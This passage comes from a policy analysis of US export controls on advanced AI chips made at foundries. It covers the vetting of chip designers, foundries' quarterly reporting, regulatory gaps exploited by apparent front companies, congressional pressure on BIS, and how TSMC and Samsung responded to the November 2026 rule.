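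BIS also did not include a question about where the design came from. It could have asked which earlier chips the company had designed, how many engineers worked on this one and whether another company had supplied parts of the layout. A front company could invent a development history, but the foundry could compare it with the company's size and previous orders.

### The foundry's quarterly reports

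The foundry sends BIS the completed form every quarter for each authorized designer it supplies, together with the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantities sold. BIS gave this job to the foundries because only a few operate at this level, far fewer than the designers and packaging companies they work with. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025.

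BIS can compare reports from several foundries, while each foundry sees only its own customers. TSMC, for example, cannot see that one of its customers has also placed an order with Samsung, or that two customers with different names gave Samsung and TSMC the same contact person. BIS can also check the names against intelligence that it cannot share with a foundry. It is therefore more likely to notice a company that splits a large order between several suppliers to look smaller.

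The wording may leave a gap in this record. A foundry must report when it makes chips for an authorized designer that are classified under 3A090.a or that it must presume are. But the paragraph on quantities mentions only chips "classified under" 3A090.a. Once a designer attests that its chip is weaker, the foundry no longer classifies the chip there, so on a literal reading the foundry need not report how many it sold. BIS would then lack the numbers for chips whose designers may be lying. The preamble describes the reports as covering presumed chips too, which is probably what BIS meant.

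Even a complete report omits the chip's declared TPP, the die size, the packaging plant and the designer's own customers. A foundry also need not report chips it sells on 1 May until the end of August. TSMC made Sophgo's two million or more dies over at most 22 months, an average of at least 90,000 a month. At that rate, a customer could receive about 360,000 dies before BIS saw the first figures.

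BIS examines a designer closely once before moving it from authorized to approved status. After that, the foundry can stop sending BIS regular reports on what the designer buys. BIS has reserved the right to require reports on approved designers too, and should probably do so for newer and smaller ones, since a company's ownership and customers can change a lot in a few years.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much BIS uses the reports. At least one member of the House of Representatives has doubted that the government was enforcing the customer checks, and called on it to enforce a Biden-era export control so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers" (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

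### The deadline and the 180-day limit

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Until 13 April 2026, a designer only had to meet the three conditions. After that date, it would also need to have applied for approved status, and it would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. ArentFox Schiff also reads the rule as requiring an application within the past 180 days.

Six days before the cut-off, BIS postponed it to 31 December 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that designers needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process applications. It gives no figures for applications received, approved or refused, and it added no names to the list. The need for an extension after nearly fifteen months suggests that few designers had completed the process, either because they had not applied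 or because BIS had not ruled on their applications.

BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. That would bring the original 33 to 53, about a tenth of the 534 customers TSMC had in 2025, although many of those customers do not use advanced nodes. The estimate comes from the rule's paperwork section and does not look like a careful forecast. BIS put the extra work connected with the 20 designers at 385 hours, exactly the figure it had used in January 2025 for 1,704 submissions under two licence exceptions. It also allowed only about half an hour for each request, hardly enough for a company to describe its ownership, government ties and future chips.

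The 180-day limit can put designers that apply early at a disadvantage. Suppose one designer applied on 1 June 2026 and another applies on 31 December, and BIS decides neither case for a year. Under the regulation's wording, the first designer loses its authorized status as soon as the cut-off passes, because its 180 days ran out in November, while the second keeps its status until 29 June 2027. Any designer that applied before early July 2026 and is still waiting for an answer also loses its status at New Year. BIS surely did not intend to punish companies for applying promptly, and it could correct this by counting the 180 days from the cut-off or the application, whichever is later.

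The limit also does not work well as a security measure. The regulation does not end a designer's authorized status if BIS refuses its application, so a rejected company could apparently keep attesting to its own chips until the 180 days end. The company may also reapply, and the regulation does not make clear whether that starts a new 180-day period. An honest designer, meanwhile, can lose its status just because the committee does not decide in time.

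The November 2026 rule does not appear to have changed these dates. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns the 31 December cut-off, the 180-day limit or the form. The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains the form and the reporting duty, but that may only be to add BIS's new reporting requirement for shipments to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries.

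The rule made vetted status much more valuable. According to 이, designers can no longer use the packaging routes if they or their ultimate parents are based in the five countries or in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. A Malaysian designer also fails the location test for authorized status, so it can now overcome the presumption only through approval. BIS will therefore probably receive more applications just as existing authorized designers have to submit theirs.

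### What the industry asked for

The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its comments in March 2025. Its members make up more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of the non-US industry. In its seven comments on the foundry provisions, the association did not challenge the vetting form, the quarterly reports or the 180-day limit. Many of its largest members were already on the approved list, so these requirements fell mainly on other companies.

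The association's main request about designers was for BIS to extend a US company's approval to all its wholly owned subsidiaries, wherever they are. It argued that the parent is responsible for their compliance anyway, and that foreign competitors would take any business the subsidiaries lost. The request is reasonable for a subsidiary in Germany or India, but a design office in China could face the same pressure as a packaging plant there. BIS could accept the request for subsidiaries outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and require the parent to sign for chips designed in those places.

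Another of the association's proposals would have hurt start-ups, perhaps by accident. To keep test companies off the packaging list, the association suggested that BIS consider "only entities that have designed integrated circuits" or packaged them. This wording leaves out companies that only have credible plans to do either, so a new designer would need a finished design before it could apply.

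BIS's reasoning in January 2025 answers some of the association's other requests better than others:

| Request | BIS's reasoning in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors | Chips below 50 billion can exceed the performance limits. This does not show that chips below 10 billion can. |
| Drop the early attestation when wafers go to an approved packaging company | Packaging can make a die part of a more powerful product. An attestation after packaging would address this too. |
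| Leave out dummy transistors | The technical note counts active and passive transistors, without giving a reason. |
| Exempt shared prototype wafers and foundries' own test chips | BIS did not discuss either. |

The requests about prototypes and test chips concern foundries' daily work, so foundries probably complained to BIS partly through the association. BIS took up none of these points in its April 2026 rule, which changed only the date.

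Some of the smaller designers that used the packaging routes 이 describes were in places where they could not become authorized designers. Others may have preferred to rely on a packaging company's transistor count rather than have the foundry send their ownership details and sales figures to a foreign government every quarter.

### Hidden owners, later buyers and the designer's own figures

The vetting gives BIS the designer's name, an account of who owns it and, for authorized designers, some record of what it buys. BIS previously lacked this information for most foundry customers. A front company has to give false answers in writing, which makes it easier for the government to prove deception later. But a company can answer every question about ownership truthfully and still be working for someone else. No public evidence shows that Huawei owned any part of Sophgo. Sophgo's known ties were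 to Bitmain, so even a perfect check of its shareholders might not have led to Huawei.

A foundry has few ways to find a designer's hidden owner. Some countries do not publish who ultimately owns a company, and a relative or employee can hold shares for someone else. A Chinese investor can also have a great deal of influence over a young designer without becoming its parent, through a minority stake, a large loan or the promise of its only big order. The January rule does not set a percentage at which an investor's stake becomes a problem. US officials can investigate more thoroughly than a foundry by using intelligence and on-site reviews, but they do so for companies that seek approval, and an authorized designer may not have applied yet.

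BIS learns even less about what happens after delivery. The form covers the parties to the foundry's transaction, but the designer may sell the chips to a distributor months later. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so the designer can classify its own product when it exports it. Sending a chip that exceeds the limits to China without a licence is still illegal, but no independent company has to check the classification at that point. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described the two January 2025 rules as working in tandem. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement would have covered many of these later sales, but BIS has since repealed it.

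The designer still supplies the chip's performance figures. Vetting makes a false figure less likely, but nobody has to test the chip before the foundry accepts the figure. BIS could add the process node, die area and declared total processing performance (TPP) to the quarterly reports with little extra work, since the foundry already has all three. An official could then compare a chip's size and claimed performance with those of known AI processors, which only TSMC could do in Sophgo's case.

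## Orders placed by companies outside China

The January 2025 rule made it hard for a Chinese designer to order an AI die under its own name. It was less effective against a company registered elsewhere that orders on a Chinese buyer's behalf, because the licence requirement also depends on the chip's destination and recipient. Between May 2025 and November 2026, it was unclear whether a foundry needed a licence to ship AI dies to an unvetted designer in a country such as Singapore.

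### PowerAIR

TSMC may already have had a customer of this kind. Pan (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post article *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, a little-known Singapore company. Three unnamed sources said that TSMC had checked its clients after its die was found in Huawei's AI processor, and had found a possible breach of US export controls.

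According to Singapore's business register, PowerAIR was established in September 2023, has its registered office in a downtown skyscraper, and lists engineering design and consultancy as its main activities. Pan found no website, phone number or email address for the company. TSMC and Huawei did not respond to questions.

Anyone can check the register, but the rest of the story depends on Pan's three sources. Lee and Hsiao, in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, relied on Pan's report and on articles based on it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties* adds that TSMC could not identify the end user of PowerAIR's chips, which Pan does not mention. Nobody has reported what PowerAIR ordered, whether TSMC delivered any of it, or who owned the company. Pan's report is reasonable evidence that TSMC found a customer it no longer trusted, but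 it does not establish that PowerAIR was working for Huawei.

Even so, PowerAIR is the kind of customer a foundry has to worry about. TSMC at least knew that Sophgo, with offices in Beijing, was a Chinese company. PowerAIR had a Singapore address and almost no public presence. The first question on BIS's vetting form is whether the customer has no website, and PowerAIR would have done badly on the form. But the form is for authorized designers, and a company headquartered in Singapore cannot be one.

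### Why the presumption does not always lead to a licence

Suppose a new company in Singapore, with no known owner in China, orders the invented 640-square-millimetre processor from TSMC. It wants TSMC to send the bare dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia that is not on BIS's list. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC would have to work through the following steps:

1. The die is a logic chip made at an advanced node, so TSMC has to presume that it belongs in 3A090.a.
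2. The customer is neither an approved nor an authorized designer, so its datasheet cannot overcome the presumption. The plant's transistor count cannot either, because BIS has not approved the plant.
3. TSMC therefore treats the die as a 3A090.a chip and checks whether such a chip needs a licence for Malaysia and for this customer.
4. If it does, TSMC has to apply for a licence or turn down the order. If it does not, TSMC can ship the dies.

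The presumption only determines how the chip is classified. If no licence requirement covers the shipment, TSMC can fully comply with the foundry due diligence rule and still ship a chip it must presume is a powerful AI processor to a customer it doesn't know.

BIS wrote the foundry rule assuming that such a requirement would always exist. Since November 2023, 3A090 chips had needed a licence to go to certain countries, including China but not Singapore or Malaysia, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the foundry rule, extended the requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world.

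The table compares the requirements for an AI die that no accepted source has vouched for. The bottom row assumes that the foundry does not know of a Chinese buyer behind the order.

| Recipient | November 2023 rules | January 2025 rules as written | After the May 2025 announcement | After the May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence | Disputed | Licence |
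| Malaysian company with no known Chinese parent | No licence | Licence or exception | No licence, on a literal reading | No licence, on a literal reading |

### How the worldwide requirement lapsed

Most exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The press release did not mention dropping the foundry rule.

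The announcement also put older controls on Chinese companies in doubt. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy at the State Department and the White House under President Biden, explained to Schneider (2026), in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Emergency Pod*, that BIS had deleted a separate provision for overseas units of Chinese companies when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule's worldwide licence requirement for AI chips made it redundant. With the worldwide requirement unenforced, a company reading the regulations literally could find no enforced provision that stopped it from selling AI chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

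However, BIS had not repealed anything. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the press release as announcing a "planned rescission". The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations, so a foundry that shipped without a licence was relying on a statement about enforcement that did not mention foundries. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

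BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its April notice extending the deadlines for authorized designers, BIS cited the worldwide requirement alongside the presumption, as if both still applied. This suggests that its officials considered the foundry rule to be in force. It does not settle whether a licence was necessary for Singapore, because the rule would have had some effect even if it was not, for example on shipments to China.

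Lawyers and politicians have also described the foundry rule in incompatible ways. In January 2025, ArentFox Schiff wrote that it "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote that it "does not itself require export licenses". Warren's description fits the structure of the regulations better, because the presumption is a note about classification and the licence requirement is in a different part. But a foundry whose lawyers read the rule as ArentFox Schiff did would have had good reason to keep applying for licences.

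### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirms that AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need a licence. The requirement applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. BIS reasoned that the requirement dated from November 2023, so its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never affected it.

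The same reasoning did not cover anyone else. BIS wrote that its non-enforcement policy still applied to chips that were not for such companies, and it made no exception for chips from a foundry. If anything, this strengthened the case that TSMC could ship to the invented Singapore designer without a licence, because BIS had now put the limits of its policy in writing.

McGuire pointed out the omission the next day in a post quoted by Asia Times, writing that BIS had not said it would enforce TSMC's duty to carry out extra checks on AI chip orders. He told Schneider that a Chinese company could no longer order openly through its own subsidiary, but "some random company in Malaysia" could still send TSMC a design for an AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell. McGuire had helped to build the system he was defending, but the text of the guidance supports him on this point.

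### Congress and BIS

On 8 June, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Andy Kim wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asking the agency to address custom chips that foundries make for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Nellis, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*, Reuters). They argued that leaving this gap open would undermine every other restriction on China's access to computing power. The guidance arguably covered subsidiaries already, since it applied to anyone exporting the chips, but it did not help a foundry with a customer whose connection to China was hidden.

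*Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which BIS added to its guidance on 17 June, contains a single question. In answering it, BIS confirmed that the guidance also covers products that contain the chips, but did not mention foundries. However, the document's file name began with "fdd-faqs", and FDD commonly stands for the foundry due diligence rule. Warren later complained that BIS had quietly renamed the file. Six days after the document appeared, Politico Pro ran a story headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The file name proves little by itself, but together with the headline it suggests that BIS had prepared guidance for foundries and then dropped it.

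At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July, Representative Young Kim told Kessler that Chinese companies were hiring foundries like TSMC through shell companies. Kessler replied that if a foundry supplied advanced AI chips to a front for a company in a D:5 country, "that would absolutely be a violation", according to Wang and LaMattina's report for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*.

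This did not satisfy Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In a letter to Kessler dated 17 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that he had failed to confirm whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Without it, she argued, foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries, as TSMC had for Sophgo. The comparison is slightly misleading, because Sophgo was headquartered in China and chips for such a company still needed a licence. It was unclear in 2026 whether an intermediary from another country could obtain advanced chips as Sophgo had.

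Warren invoked a 2018 statute that entitles senior members of the relevant committees to information BIS has obtained under the export rules, and set a deadline of 7 August. She made six requests, which included

- anything BIS had written to foundries or packaging companies about whether they needed a licence,
- records of licence applications for chips covered by the foundry rule,
- the foundries' quarterly reports and vetting forms, and
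- every draft of the renamed document.

The licence application records could be the most revealing. If foundries believed the worldwide requirement still bound them, some should have applied for licences to supply unvetted designers in countries such as Singapore, unless they had turned away all such orders. The quarterly reports would not show these orders, because foundries report only on authorized designers.

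In a letter on 6 August, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised BIS for its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries and supported its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (House Select Committee on China, 2026). But he warned that foundries might conclude they could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule.

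One of the two remedies Moolenaar proposed was for BIS to issue guidance, as it had in May, stating that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports from foundries. This would be quick, and he thought many companies already read the rules this way. But BIS could not repeat the argument it made in May, that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, because the worldwide requirement, as Moolenaar acknowledged, first appeared in that rule. BIS would have had to announce that it was enforcing one part of the requirement while ignoring the rest. It was free to do that, but a foundry facing a penalty could have called it arbitrary.

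Alternatively, BIS could have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and created a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies. This would have been sounder because the foundry rule would no longer have depended on a rule that the administration disliked. The new requirement would not have applied to Nvidia and other sellers of finished chips. The burden would have fallen mainly on unvetted designers that could not use the packaging routes. US law exempts such rules from the usual public consultation, as BIS had noted in April, so BIS could have acted fairly quickly once the administration agreed on a text.

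BIS is not known to have replied publicly to any of the three letters. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced licence requirements for more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

### Whether chips reached China this way

There is no public evidence that a foundry shipped AI dies to a Chinese front company because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. Warren's letter relies on the Politico Pro report, and she quotes its statement that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing. She cites no order, designer or foundry.

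The only published estimate of quantity concerns finished processors. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have been exported while the opening for Chinese subsidiaries existed. The chips affected included Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which a subsidiary could buy ready-made and install in a data centre abroad. The estimate cannot be used to infer how many dies foundries might have shipped, because a front company ordering from a foundry needs a complete chip design, many months of manufacturing time and somewhere to package the dies.

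The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* mentions both routes and reports officials' concern that Chinese companies could have had chips made at TSMC without a licence. McGuire told Schneider that companies had been calling the sales legal and that there were "a lot of rumors" of shipments, but that he did not know who had used the gap or on what scale. He added that the government would not know either, because sellers that need no licence do not have to report their shipments.

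Moolenaar's letter is evidence against large-scale use of the foundry route. He wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect. He asked BIS whether it had found any diversion caused by failures to follow the rule, and did not claim to know of a case himself. The committee was pressing for stricter enforcement, so it had good reason to mention any case it knew of. But its knowledge may have come largely from the foundries, and a foundry that a front company had deceived would believe it had complied and say so.

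TSMC also had practical reasons to avoid unvetted customers. It still faced a possible penalty over the Sophgo dies, and Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* notes that TSMC's most advanced production lines were reportedly sold out through 2028. TSMC would gain little by giving scarce capacity to a company it knew nothing about. The capacity argument is weaker for older processes, such as the 7 nm process TSMC used for Huawei's dies, because a front company would not have to compete with Nvidia for that capacity.

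SemiAnalysis came closest to a specific allegation with its claim about Huawei's network switches and data-centre processor, but it did not name the shell companies or say where they were based. Such chips may also not meet the performance threshold in 3A090.a, so even a confirmed case would not show that the lapse in enforcement had let AI processors through.

### The ban on knowing violations

Kessler's answer to Young Kim was correct but incomplete. Chips for a company headquartered in China require a licence, even if the order is in a Singapore company's name. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS also reminded companies that they may not proceed with a transaction when they have "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, or "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export controls, BIS published the statement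 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, along with a guide containing 11 red flags and seven steps for checking customers.

Despite the gap in the rules, a foundry that knew it was supplying Huawei through a front company was breaking the law throughout 2025 and 2026. Even a deceived foundry ran some risk, because the US government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the company knew about them.

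But the ban on knowing violations was already in force when TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, and it did not stop their production. If the rule only bars foundries from knowingly supplying front companies, stopping the supply again depends on whether the foundry detects the deception.

If the worldwide requirement is enforced, TSMC cannot ship the invented Singapore designer's bare dies to the unapproved plant, however convincing the designer's story is. It has to use a packaging company that BIS accepts or apply for a licence, and an application would let US officials check the customer against their intelligence before any dies leave Taiwan. Without the requirement, TSMC asks who the chips are for, and the designer names a data-centre operator in Singapore and produces a purchase contract. If TSMC finds nothing that contradicts this, it can ship the dies without BIS learning of the order.

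McGuire doubted that foundries would look hard enough, and told Schneider that companies generally do not police such orders strictly. That fairly describes what happened with Sophgo. He also said that TSMC could fill one unless it had "very clear knowledge" that the customer was Chinese. The law is stricter than that, since a foundry that deliberately ignores strong warning signs can also be liable.

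### What the foundry had to judge

Without a licence requirement for such orders, TSMC would have had to decide for itself whether to accept a company like PowerAIR. The missing website and phone number are warning signs, but a start-up working in secret might have neither, and a registered office in a skyscraper is common for small companies. TSMC would also have had to decide how much proof of the end user was enough, when every document came from the customer or someone the customer had introduced.

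TSMC seems to have judged PowerAIR strictly in the end. If Tom's Hardware is right that TSMC dropped the company because it could not identify the end user, TSMC acted without waiting for proof of diversion. That is close to how the presumption works, and any foundry could have kept to the same standard in 2025 and 2026 by requiring approved packaging for every unvetted designer. According to Pan, however, TSMC checked PowerAIR only after outsiders had found TSMC's die in a Huawei product. By then PowerAIR had existed for about a year, and TSMC could have noticed that it had no website just as easily when it became a customer.

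A cautious foundry also could not be sure that its competitors were as careful. Moolenaar feared that the whole industry might adopt the lenient reading, or that a foundry might use the ambiguity "as cover" if BIS later tried to penalise it. A foundry that accepted a front company in good faith would not have filed a licence application or a quarterly report. BIS would probably have learned of the mistake only if an informant came forward, its own intelligence picked up the order, or somebody took the product apart.

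## The November 2026 rule and the orders it stopped

BIS stopped leaving part of this judgement to foundries on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect. Until then, a foundry could ship an advanced chip for an unvetted designer if the foundry or an approved company packaged it and attested to a low transistor count. Designers from China and some other countries can no longer use either packaging route, so most of their advanced chips now need a licence. Within days, TSMC and Samsung had stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers.

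BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented and can be revised afterwards. It filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, giving foundries three days' notice. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, but this does little for a designer whose wafers were halfway through production, which takes months.

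The change for foundries got little publicity. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a measure about data centres and does not mention foundries. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI, under a recent executive order.) It states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS has the technical staff who deal with foundries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the data-centre part requires exporters to get a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country with more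 than 12 million TPP of computing power, about as much as 760 of Nvidia's H100s.

### The routes that remain

Whether a packaging company's count is acceptable now depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The table combines the new restrictions, as 이 describes them, with the conditions BIS set in January 2025 for approved and authorized designers. The United States restricts Group D:1 countries for national security reasons and Group D:4 countries because of missile proliferation.

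| Base of the designer or its ultimate parent | Can the designer vouch for its own chip? | Can the foundry or an approved packaging company vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|
| China or another D:5 country | No | No |
| Another country in Group D:1 or D:4 | Only if BIS has approved the designer | No |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if BIS has approved the designer | No |
| Taiwan, or a country in Group A:1 or A:5 | Yes, if approved or authorized | Yes |
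| A country on none of these lists, such as the Philippines | Only if BIS has approved the designer | Yes |

If the designer and its parent are in different rows, the stricter row applies, so the Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company has no route left. A Western company's design office in Shanghai may also have none if BIS regards the office as the designer. That possibility makes the Semiconductor Industry Association's request to extend a parent's approval to its subsidiaries more urgent.

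A Chinese designer can now get an advanced chip from a foundry only with a licence. BIS said the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced production in third countries. This suggests that officials want to see the orders, but not necessarily to refuse them all. However, BIS normally presumes it will refuse a licence for an AI chip shipped to China from a third country. If it treats a television chip the same way because the foundry must presume it is an AI chip, the licence requirement amounts to a ban.

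The licensing system may also be slow. In January 2025 BIS expected only 375 extra applications a year, because the packaging routes would deal with the rest. If one in twenty of TSMC's 12,682 products were an advanced chip for a Chinese designer, TSMC's customers alone would need more than 600 licences. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) links to a report the Chinese news outlet published on 20 November. According to its headline, the United States had received applications to export 3.4 million chips for Chinese companies and had approved 879,000, many of which had not shipped. Those were probably finished processors such as Nvidia's H200, which BIS treats more leniently, so a foundry's customers can't expect to do better.

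### What Chinese designers could still order before 19 November

After the Sophgo affair, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Caixin also reported that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC and Samsung.

Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made these chips. Those arrangements are hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's November 2024 order, in which the department told TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to China. The department may have dropped the order once the presumption was in force, or the order may have covered only chips above a certain performance level. Nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

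The January 2025 rule itself allowed such orders, because a chip that passed the transistor-count test needed no licence for China if its actual performance was also outside entry 3A090.

A Chinese designer could get a useful but limited processor this way. At the transistor density of Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm die with 30 billion transistors measures 457 square millimetres. A data-centre die of that size must have a TPP below 1,600 to avoid both paragraphs of the entry, because at 1,600 its performance density would be 3.5 (1,600 ÷ 457), above the 3.2 at which paragraph .b begins. The best legal chip would therefore have a little under a third of the A100's TPP of 4,992. That is poor for training large models but could be enough for running smaller ones, and a buyer could install many such chips together.

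A designer willing to lie could get more. A 457-square-millimetre die with the same performance per square millimetre as the A100 would have a TPP of about 2,760. Once the packaging company had attested to the transistor count, the foundry no longer had to presume that the chip was for data centres. The designer could then describe it as a processor for cars, which the entry covers only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and sell it to server makers.

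TSMC may have had its own protection against this. According to The Straits Times, it could check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to determine whether the controls applied to them. The packaging routes involve no check of computing power, so either TSMC was doing more than the presumption required or Reuters's sources were describing the transistor count loosely. An additional check would make sense, because a chip that exceeded the limits still needed a licence, however few transistors it had. But TSMC would still have had difficulty judging peak speed from a layout and the customer's figures.

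### How TSMC applied the rule

TSMC called a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US export licence, two people who had seen the company's guidance told Reuters. They said it would generally limit affected Chinese designers to its 28 and 40 nm processes, and only for chips that do not use HBM or need advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and would not comment on market rumours, so these details come only from the two sources.

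The choice of 28 nm follows from the presumption, which does not cover chips with planar transistors, the older type that TSMC uses in its 28 and 40 nm processes.

The conditions on memory and packaging go further than the presumption, but they have a technical justification. Google's first TPU, an AI chip from 2015, was made at 28 nm and performed 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. That is a TPP of 736 on a die of at most 331 square millimetres. At the same performance per square millimetre, a die of 858 square millimetres, the largest area that one exposure can print, would have a TPP of about 1,900. Three of these in one package would exceed the 4,800 threshold. TSMC avoids making parts for such a processor by refusing advanced packaging, at least if the designer has no other company to join the dies.

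TSMC is also looking more closely at who its customers are. Its guidance requires staff to examine where a customer operates, who its parent companies and major shareholders are, who will package the chips and how the chips will be shipped. The checks cover orders placed through overseas subsidiaries or intermediaries, including companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

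The test for the packaging routes concerns only the designer and its ultimate parent, but TSMC now apparently wants to know about major shareholders too. A Chinese fund with 30 per cent of a Taiwanese designer, for example, is not its parent. BIS gave foundries a reason to ask, because to comply with the data-centre control they must investigate customers' "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, Macau or another D:5 country. TSMC's experience with Sophgo and PowerAIR is probably another reason.

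Some customers outside China were affected too. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese developers while it reviewed whether they complied. The non-Chinese developers may have been based in one of the five newly restricted countries, or TSMC may still have been working out who owned them.

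### Samsung and the Korean packaging companies

The Financial Times was the first to report the suspensions at both foundries, on the day the rule took effect. Four days later, Caixin reported that Samsung had told some Chinese customers it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it sought licences from the Commerce Department. Neither report gives the number of customers or the value of the orders.

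The loss of these orders may matter more to Samsung than to TSMC, whose most advanced lines were reportedly sold out through 2028. Samsung has struggled to win enough foundry customers in recent years, and Chinese designers that could not get capacity at TSMC were obvious customers to pursue. Samsung cannot recover the business simply by lowering its prices, because the designers it has lost need a licence whichever foundry they use.

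Six South Korean companies are on BIS's list of approved packaging companies: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. Their status let them vouch for chips from small designers that BIS had not vetted, a service that 이 calls a "fast track". They can no longer do this for Chinese or South-East Asian designers, and the article reports fears that both Korean foundries and packaging companies will suffer.

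As a result, approved status matters much less. Designers in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and most Western countries can vouch for their own chips as authorized designers, so they rarely need a packaging company's count. Those who still need one are mainly from countries on none of the lists, where few companies design advanced chips.

Demand could recover in 2027, after the deadline for authorized designers passes. A small Korean or Taiwanese designer that never applied for approval, or is still waiting when its 180 days end, will again have to rely on the foundry or an approved packaging company. If the current dates hold, the Korean companies might then gain work from customers at home, though this probably would not make up for the Chinese orders.

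### From judging the chip to judging its designer

A company in Shenzhen and another in Hsinchu, Taiwan, each design a 60-square-millimetre television chip for TSMC's 16 nm process. Each chip has at most 1.7 billion transistors, and neither could train an AI model of any importance. Until 19 November, TSMC could ship both after an approved company had packaged them and attested to their transistor counts. TSMC can still ship the Hsinchu company's chip to a television factory in China, but it now needs a licence to ship the Shenzhen company's, even if the two circuits are identical.

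BIS had already considered nationality in January 2025, when it refused to accept Chinese designers' own statements about their chips, but it still let a third party show that a chip was harmless. According to the law firm WSGR, the three ways around the presumption were meant to exclude the many low-risk transactions that it would otherwise cover. A truthful count from a trusted American or Taiwanese company no longer makes a difference for a Chinese designer.

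Some press accounts describe the change less precisely. Foundries' reliance on the customer's specifications had already ended for Chinese customers in January 2025, but Morales presents the new rule as ending it. As far as Morrison Foerster's list of changes shows, the control list still excludes weaker chips not meant for data centres, although Faisal writes that the rule abolishes an exemption for chips designed for non-AI uses, such as phones. The rule instead removes a way for Chinese designers to get the foundry to apply this exclusion.

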